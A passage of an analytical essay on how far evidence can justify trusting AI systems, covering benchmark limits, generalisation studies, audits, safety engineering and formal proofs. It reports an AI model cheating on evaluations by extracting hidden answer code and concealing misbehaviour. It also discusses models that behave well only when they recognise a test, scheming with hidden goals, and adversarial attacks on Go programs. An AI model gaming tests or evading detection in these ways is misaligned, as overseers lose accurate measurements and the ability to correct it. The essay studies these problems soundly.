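Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a test can determine a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR has been running out of such tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer. Only five were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none was over 30. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95%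 confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Near the ceiling, the estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR (2026) fitted several other reasonable curves to the same results, and the estimates of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. The estimates of its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, varied by a factor of two. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

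A fitted curve can also misrepresent results in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks and none of the two- to four-hour tasks, but the curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the biggest problem was deciding what counted as a success. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out raised it to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

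Plotting accuracy against difficulty also requires a scale of difficulty, and the time a task takes humans is an uneven one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. It found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the curve to 300 hours must assume that the scale has no more such irregularities.

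METR's November update raised the ceiling of its tests by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is a success for people who had extrapolated METR's trend, but confirming it required new tasks and new checking.

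A horizon measured on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work of the same length. On METR's strictest scoring, Sol should succeed more than half the time on tasks shorter than 11 hours. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed only 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. However, OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's success rates for the two task lengths have also risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March.

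### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

If people can check only the easier tasks, developers can reliably train a system only on those, and its skill at harder ones has to come from generalisation. Researchers study this by pretending that they can't check some tasks whose answers they know.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on answers from much weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors who know less than the system they supervise. The strong models generally did better than their weak teachers, an encouraging early result. They measured this improvement by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 80% when trained on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two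 thirds of the gap.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions in the same field as models trained on hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun et al., 2024) found that models that grade answers could generalise from easy to hard problems even when models that produce answers did not.

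Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after measuring difficulty in a different way. They took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and used a standard method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, so that the chance of a right answer is

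1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

Training mostly helped with groups of questions close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest group helped with the next few groups, but the benefit quickly disappeared in the harder half of the questions. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large, training sometimes left a model worse than before. The pattern varied by benchmark, and some models generalised moderately well on primary-school word problems.

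Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies may have been too optimistic because most of them used human ideas of difficulty, which poorly match what models find difficult. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. If the questions that people call hard include many that models find easy, a model trained on easy questions will seem to generalise further than it does.

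This study also has limits, since its largest model had 14 billion parameters and commercial developers don't train a model on a single level of difficulty. None of these studies could include tasks beyond human ability, because researchers needed to know the correct answers. The gap between what people can check and what a superhuman system can do might be as narrow as the gap between neighbouring difficulty groups, or much wider than any gap in the experiments.

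### Simple mistakes by superhuman Go programs

A superhuman system can fail even on tasks people can judge, although the argument from difficulty might suggest that it is uncertain only beyond them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The new program won nearly every game by steering KataGo into unusual positions where KataGo made serious blunders, even though amateurs could beat the new program. Good human players learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

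KataGo had repeatedly beaten strong opponents, and its record was accurate. But nearly all of those opponents were trying to play good Go, so the record included few positions like those that exposed the weakness. People could understand the blunders once they had seen them.

Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: a version of KataGo that had trained on examples of the troublesome positions, another that they trained repeatedly against new attackers, and a program they built with a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on those attacks.

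An attacker with unlimited practice against a program will find weaknesses that ordinary opponents never encounter, so a Go student can still rely on KataGo's analysis of a normal game. But the student can't infer that a program that plays better than every person on average will play at least as well as a person in every position.

### Errors that survive review

The AI Security Institute's argument concerns a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Under the plan, each generation of AI agents helps researchers judge whether the next generation is safe. The result, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, is an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer has the new agents help assess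 their successors.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose reviewers would catch 80 of the 100 errors in an agent's reports. If training removes nine tenths of those 80 and none of the rest, 8 visible errors and 20 invisible ones remain. The reports now contain 28 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would catch only 29% of them instead of 80%. In the earlier example about fallible reviewers, this corresponds to a fall in both e and d.

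AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers won't be looking for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Errors in different pieces of research may also be correlated, because agents share weights, training data and assumptions. Suppose we start from even odds that a new system is safe, and ten papers each double those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how such systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is roughly fifty times as high. A reviewer could check each paper, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident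 that the system is safe.

Human research has all these problems to some degree. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Science usually recovers from such errors because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research may not be able to recover this way, because a mistaken assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

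They concede that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch. They identify ways review could fail and give reasons to expect those failures, but they don't establish how common undetected errors are or will be. The point about correlation seems the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on AI being worse than people at any single task.

### Behaviour that nobody can safely test

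The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Suppose we want to know whether an AI system would refuse an opportunity to take control from people. We can give it fake opportunities, but we can't give it a real one without risking disaster. The pharmacist could check the neonatal dose before anyone gave it to a baby, but here the check itself is dangerous, so a track record of safe behaviour can't include the cases that matter most.

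The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. A system that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to test on any ordinary computer network, and one that is very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to at length. Developers therefore have fewer safe tests for the systems that most need testing. Some situations are also impossible to create in advance, such as a world where someone has already cured cancer.

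A system might also behave well because it recognises a test. METR considered this possibility when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect these problems, it could probably detect worse ones. But METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record can therefore be a reason for less trust, unless there is other evidence that the behaviour has improved.

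### The optimists' replies

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about parts of the problem. He is confident his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although his friend has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt. And an AI system needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one.

We can justifiably trust the friend without a direct test because we know a great deal about how people's behaviour in small matters relates to their behaviour in large ones. We know much less about this for AI systems. For the moon landing, engineers used well-tested physics to predict how the parts would behave in conditions they couldn't fully reproduce on Earth. Both examples support trusting something untested when we understand what its behaviour depends on.

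Carlsmith's stronger reply is that researchers could gain such an understanding of AI. They can run a system through a huge variety of safe situations, change one detail at a time, and compare versions trained differently. Psychologists can't do anything like this with people. He suggests that researchers may soon test AI systems far more thoroughly than anyone tests the people we trust most. He acknowledges that we don't yet know whether the results would extend to dangerous situations.

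Some optimists expect ability to spread from tasks that a computer can grade to tasks that it can't. Bowkis and colleagues associate this view with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and note that models are already good at some fuzzy tasks, including writing. But they argue that developers can train for writing directly because people judge it fairly reliably, so success there is weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is flawed. METR's results on designing evaluations support this argument for now, but they come from the models of late 2026, and models have overcome many earlier weaknesses.

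Another reply is that we can advance in small steps. If each system is only slightly better than the last, people and the older system together may be able to check the new one. This seems the most practical of the replies, but small risks add up. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of missing a serious problem, the chance of at least one miss in ten generations would be about 18%.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

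In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

The checked manuscripts are strong evidence that the model can prove difficult new theorems, but their perfect record doesn't show that the unchecked ones are probably correct too. An incorrect proof can't pass Lean's check, so as long as the formal statements match the intended theorems, the checked group was bound to have a perfect record however often the model makes mistakes.

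Consider two invented models that each write 100 manuscripts, 60 of which end up with Lean proofs.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct manuscripts | 90 | 65 |
| Correct and checked in Lean | 60 | 60 |
| Correct but unchecked | 30 | 5 |
| Incorrect (all unchecked) | 10 | 35 |
| Share of unchecked manuscripts that are correct | 75% | 12.5% |

Models X and Y can both have 60 checked proofs with no errors, even though most of X's unchecked manuscripts are right and most of Y's are wrong.

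Mathematicians therefore need to know why a manuscript has no Lean proof. If nobody has written the Lean definitions that its branch of mathematics needs, the lack of a proof is no sign of a mistake. But if the model tried hard to produce a proof and failed, that failure is a warning that the manuscript may contain a mistake. Mathematicians could judge manuscripts without Lean proofs much better if developers published the number of attempts and failures in each field.

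Mathematicians can also examine a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts, but this would take a lot of expert time, and they will probably want to read the most famous claims first. The error rate among those claims could be higher than in the other manuscripts if the problems are harder, or lower if OpenAI took more care over them.

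## Evidence that can support trust in a new domain

Mathematicians who examine a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts learn about that group directly, so they don't have to assume it resembles the manuscripts with Lean proofs. The pharmacist could do the same with premature babies. Suppose the neonatal ward lets the model suggest doses for a trial period while a specialist decides every dose. The pharmacist picks suggestions at random and asks the specialist whether each one was right. Her sample then comes from the new domain, from all the answers the model gave there, and from the current version, so the likeness, sample and identity premises hold as long as the ward and the version stay the same. She still depends on the record premise, because the specialist's verdicts have to be correct.

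### The cost of a random audit

If she checks 300 suggestions and finds no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the error rate. To allow for one error and keep the same bound, she needs about 475 suggestions, and for two errors about 630. She should choose the number in advance, because if she plans to check 300 and continues to 475 only after finding an error, a model with a true error rate of 1% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

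These numbers hardly depend on how many answers the model gives. A company whose model answers a million questions a week can easily audit 300 of them. A ward that asks 60 questions a year would need five years to collect that many, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Someone must also decide which error rate is acceptable and who does the checking. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that public bodies need clear responsibility for such decisions and the ability to run the checks.

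Experts use their time better if they concentrate on doubtful answers. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for systems whose answers come with a confidence score, from the model or a separate verifier. An expert checks every answer that scores below a threshold and a random share of the others. The user chooses what share of the model's errors may go unchecked, and the procedure adjusts the threshold whenever the expert finds an error.

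Suppose a hospital accepts that 10% of errors escape, spot-checks 10% of the high-scoring answers and uses a step size of 0.05. Each error found in a spot check then raises the threshold by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, while each error among the low-scoring answers lowers it by 0.005. The steps differ so much because each error found in a spot check stands for about ten errors, nine of which nobody caught. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape will differ from 10% by at most (1/0.05 + 1/0.1)/n, or 30/n, where n is the expected number of errors. With 1,000 expected errors, that is 3 percentage points. With 30, the bound allows any share. Gibbs and colleagues offer a different measure for systems that rarely make mistakes.

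The proof doesn't depend on where the cases come from, so the result holds even if the patients or the model change halfway through. But the result is an average over the whole period, so many errors could still escape in the first week of a new kind of work. It also limits only the share of errors that escape. If a new domain raises the model's errors from 100 to 1,000, the number that escape can rise from 10 to 100. How much checking the method saves depends on how well the score predicts correctness. If the two are unrelated, experts must check about 90% of the answers to catch 90% of the errors. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the expert always recognises an error, which is the record premise again.

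### Proven in use

Safety engineers have long relied on records of past operation. Standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, which covers cars, let a manufacturer argue that a component is "proven in use". This means the component has worked for so long without a dangerous failure that engineers may rely on it in a new product, if the conditions of use are the same or very close.

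The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why operating conditions matter. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. As a result, one number grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) puts the chance that the initial control system would destroy the rocket at 100%. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed this problem.

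Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize engineers for often either counting an old record in full or discarding it. They calculate how much a winter record should count when a self-driving car moves to summer driving. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic situations in each season, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. The goal is to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this with no winter record, and about 89.9% confident with a record of 1,000 failure-free winter situations. The winter record adds about as much confidence as 120 more failure-free summer situations would.

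Further winter driving adds less and less evidence about summer, since none of it tests the belief that summer is no worse. In this example, the assessor has a reason for that belief, because adverse situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The pharmacist has no such reason, because what she knows about premature babies suggests their doses are harder to get right.

### 275 million miles without a death

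Even if conditions never change, a clean record can support only fairly modest claims. Rules for civil aircraft require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing could show this. For someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that software which has run for T hours without failing will run for another t hours is

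T/(T + t).

A system that has run without failure for some period has an even chance of running without failure for the same period again. To expect even odds of a billion hours without failure, a tester would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 itself acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by testing.

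In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3/p, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its car is no worse than those drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years. A test designed to allow one death would require about 435 million miles.

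A car can be safe enough and still easily fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

A company with other evidence may need less driving. According to Bishop and colleagues, 69 million miles would be enough for someone who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than required. But most of the confidence would then come from whatever made that person 90% sure.

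### Extending operation in steps

Bishop and colleagues recommend asking whether a vehicle will probably be safe for the next few months, and using those months to collect more evidence. That way, a company doesn't need to prove that the vehicle will be safe for its whole life before using it at all.

Suppose a company is 82% sure that a driverless truck in a mine has no fault that could cause an accident. If the truck does have a fault, the most worrying kind is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. For a future period as long as the past one, the worst case is a fault with a 47.5% chance of staying hidden in each period. After one period without an accident, the probability that there is no fault is

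0.82/(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475) = 90.6%.

The probability of getting through the next period is then 0.906 + 0.094 × 0.475, or 95%. Any other kind of fault gives a higher figure, so the probability is at least 95% if the original 82% was justified. With the same confidence, a company that started out 92% sure could continue operating for five times the length of the past period, while one that started out 50% sure could continue for only a fifth of that period.

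A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds trucks at a steady rate, an allowance of five times the past driving lasts about 1.45 times as long as the past period, not five times. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to aircraft. Flight tests might provide only a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. But certification can start from confidence in a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass safely, they support confidence in another six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

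The method needs both the system and its use to stay the same, so Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. They think it suits simple vehicles in mines and factories, but suits self-driving cars only in their early months on public roads, where companies often change the software. A single accident also destroys the confidence built up by the record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers cases where one success makes the next more likely, as when a car keeps driving the same easy route. A system that isn't quite good enough can then also produce a very long clean run, so a cautious assessor's confidence may eventually fall as the successes accumulate.

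A hospital could use this method to justify asking the system more questions about adult doses, but not about doses for babies, because the method assumes that future work is the same kind as past work.

### What must be the same in both places

Before we extend trust to a different kind of work, we need to know which differences matter. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory called transportability for researchers who want to apply experimental results from one population to another. The researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark every variable whose causes may work differently, or have a different distribution, in the new population. The theory's rules then show whether the old result carries over unchanged, carries over after a specific correction, or can't be carried over using the available data.

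One of their examples concerns people's language skills, which vary with age but don't themselves affect the outcome. The way patients book appointments can work the same way. Suppose a program reads 96% of younger patients' X-rays correctly and 84% of older patients'. Half the patients at its first hospital are young, so its accuracy there is 90%. The hospital didn't record ages, but it did record that half its patients booked online. 80% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones did so. The program was therefore right for 93.6% of patients who booked online and 86.4% of those who phoned.

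At a second hospital, only 20% of patients book online. Reweighting the two figures gives 0.2 × 93.6% + 0.8 × 86.4%, or 87.8%.

| Why fewer patients book online | True accuracy | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's website often fails, but its patients are the same ages | 90% | 87.8% |
| All its patients are old | 84% | 87.8% |

The estimate is wrong in both cases, and booking data can't show which one applies, however much there is. In the first case the analyst should leave the old figure unchanged, and in the second she needs to know patients' ages. To draw a causal diagram, she must state which case she believes applies, so other people can challenge that belief.

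This is the most direct support for the likeness premise, because it replaces the claim that the new task is similar with a list of things that have to stay the same. But somebody has to know enough to draw the diagram. Pharmacologists know how immature kidneys and livers slow the removal of many drugs, so they can draw much of it for premature babies. The part that leads from a question to the model's answer is still missing, because nobody knows which features of the question the model responds to.

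### Checks without an answer key

Sometimes we can find mistakes without knowing the right answers. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023) did this by looking for answers that can't all be right. In their tests, a chess program gave opposite evaluations of two positions that were really the same. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse over time and then better, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

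The pharmacist could ask for the dose for a baby of 900 grams and then, in a new conversation, for a baby of 0.9 kilograms. If the answers to 12 of 100 such pairs conflict, at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, whatever the right doses are. These tests use answers from the new domain, so they don't assume that it is like the old one. But they show only the minimum number of errors, because a model that never adjusts the dose for the baby's kidney function could still pass all of them.

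Agreement between different models has a similar weakness, even if the models learned from different data. Littlewood and Strigini discuss aircraft software that separate teams write independently, in the hope that one version will be right when another fails. The versions often fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, 80% of which are easy and 20% hard. Each model gets 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong, an overall error rate of 10%, and their errors are independent within each group. Both models are then wrong on 3.25% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. When they agree on a hard question, they are right only 69% of the time. If questions about premature babies are all hard, this lower figure applies to the pharmacist's questions about them.

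She can also ask for predictions she can check later. For some drugs, hospitals measure the level in a baby's blood after the first doses. If the model predicts that level before the laboratory measures it, she can test the model on a neonatal question within days. This strengthens the record premise because the prediction is checked against a measurement rather than someone's opinion. But it can't justify the first dose, and a correct prediction of the blood level doesn't rule out harm that appears years later.

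### Wang's theorem on evaluation without labels

Wang (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Verification Tax*, asks what anyone can learn about a model without labels (the right answers). The main result concerns calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and similarly for other levels. Wang proves that no method without labels can guarantee an estimate of calibration error to within less than one half, on a scale from 0 to 1.

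The proof compares two imaginary worlds. The model receives the same questions, gives the same answers and reports the same confidence in both, but its calibration error is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A method that uses no labels must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Adding more questions or using a more capable model as judge doesn't help, because the unlabeled data is still identical in both worlds.

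The theorem is about the worst case. It assumes only that the gap doesn't change too abruptly as confidence rises, and otherwise allows any relation between answers and truth. The figure of one half is also too high for many models, because a calibration error of 1 is possible only if the model is completely confident and always wrong, or has no confidence and is always right. The argument still works for these models, but with a smaller number. For example, if a model always reports 70% confidence, its calibration error can't exceed 0.7, so a guess of 0.35 is never off by more than 0.35.

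Wang extends the conclusion to factual accuracy and writes that a model's own reports of how often it makes things up have "zero information-theoretic content". That goes too far if it means such signals are useless in practice. In Wang's own tests on a large exam, models were more often right when they were more confident. But discovering this required labels, and checking whether it also holds in the neonatal ward would require labels from that ward. Contradictions between unlabelled answers also give some information about accuracy, because two conflicting answers can't both be right.

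This fits Garg and colleagues' proof that any estimate of accuracy from unlabelled cases rests on an assumption about the distribution shift. Consistency tests and confidence scores can help the pharmacist decide which answers to check first, but they don't remove the need to check.

### Answers that carry their own proof

A machine-checked proof can be trusted even if the model that wrote it has no track record. A person or a program writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean. The model then writes a proof in the same language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

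Suppose a model's proofs are wrong 99% of the time, and the kernel accepts one wrong proof in a million. Out of 100 million attempts, it would accept about a million correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted proof would be right 99.99% of the time. This holds even if the model has never worked in that branch of mathematics, or the supplier replaced it last night. People can therefore rely on the Lean-checked proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts without knowing how often the unreleased model makes mistakes. The calculation assumes that kernel errors are unrelated to what the model writes. A model that searched for such an error could get wrong proofs accepted much more often than one time in a million, which is a reason to check important proofs with a second, independent kernel.

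Errors are more likely to come from the translation into formal language. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a statement that looks familiar may mean something else, and the proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Littlewood and Strigini raised a similar objection to proofs about software, because a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. In 1993 they thought proof could not give nearly complete assurance for any practical problem.

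CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer, and its developers proved most of it correct. Researchers at the University of Utah reported in 2011 that they had used about six years of computing time trying to make the newest version produce wrong code, without success. They had found such errors in every other compiler they tested, and in unproved parts of earlier versions of CompCert.

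A proof could show the pharmacist that a dose follows correctly from a formula and a baby's weight, but she would need medical evidence to know whether the formula is right for premature babies.

### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction quantifies a model's uncertainty by replacing its single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a model predicts drug levels in the blood, and a pharmacist has 99 past predictions and the measured level for each. She sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 4 mg per litre. For the next patient, she reports the model's prediction plus or minus 4 mg per litre. If the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that the measured level falls within that range. This works for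 any model, but a bad one will produce very wide ranges.

The guarantee is an average over patients. If nine in ten patients are adults, and the ranges contain the true level for 95% of adults and 45% of children, the average is 90%.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in 2019. Each past case gets an importance weight, as in the reweighting of a test score. The new patient also gets a weight, and the method treats this patient's error as infinitely large because it is not yet known. If the weights of the 99 past cases add up to 99 and the new patient's weight is more than 11, the new patient has over 10% of the total. The range then becomes infinite, which amounts to "I don't know". Virani and colleagues' warning system gives the same answer when a case has no close neighbours, but here the answer follows from the guarantee the user asked for.

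The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient in the new setting could also have appeared in the old one. If no premature baby could have been among the past cases, the weight is undefined, as it was for the infants' X-rays. The user must also know the weights, and the relation between patients and drug levels must not have changed. Conformal prediction therefore relies on a precise version of the likeness premise. Its advantage is that the user sees a wide range when the past cases provide little evidence for an answer.

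### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is responding to. Someone who knows what a model relies on can check whether the new setting has it, which helps to assess the likeness premise. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could easily identify the hospital an X-ray came from. This was good reason to expect lower accuracy at a hospital where such clues no longer helped, even before anyone tested the network there.

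Drawing a conclusion about the world from an explanation of the model is harder. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step can fail even if the model is perfectly reliable (its predictions match what happens) and the explanation is perfectly faithful (it matches the model). Neither property shows that the model reaches its answers by the same process that produces the outcomes in nature.

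Suppose a drug leaves children's bodies at a rate that depends on their weight, and every child in the data has exactly the average weight for their age. A model that uses only age will predict the right dose for all of them, and a faithful explanation of the model will show that it relies on age. But it would be wrong to conclude that age controls how fast the drug leaves the body, and the model will predict too high a dose for a child who is small for their age.

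Oh and Jin accept the reliabilist view that a good record can justify belief in a prediction without any of this. Their argument concerns claims about causes and mechanisms. The example suggests that the problem also affects predictions outside the tested population, because a model that relies on age will keep working only while age and weight stay correlated.

Explanations can still suggest hypotheses that outside evidence can confirm or reject. If an explanation indicates that the model's neonatal doses depend on weight but not on kidney function, the pharmacist can ask the model for doses for two babies who differ only in kidney function, then ask the specialist whether the doses should differ.
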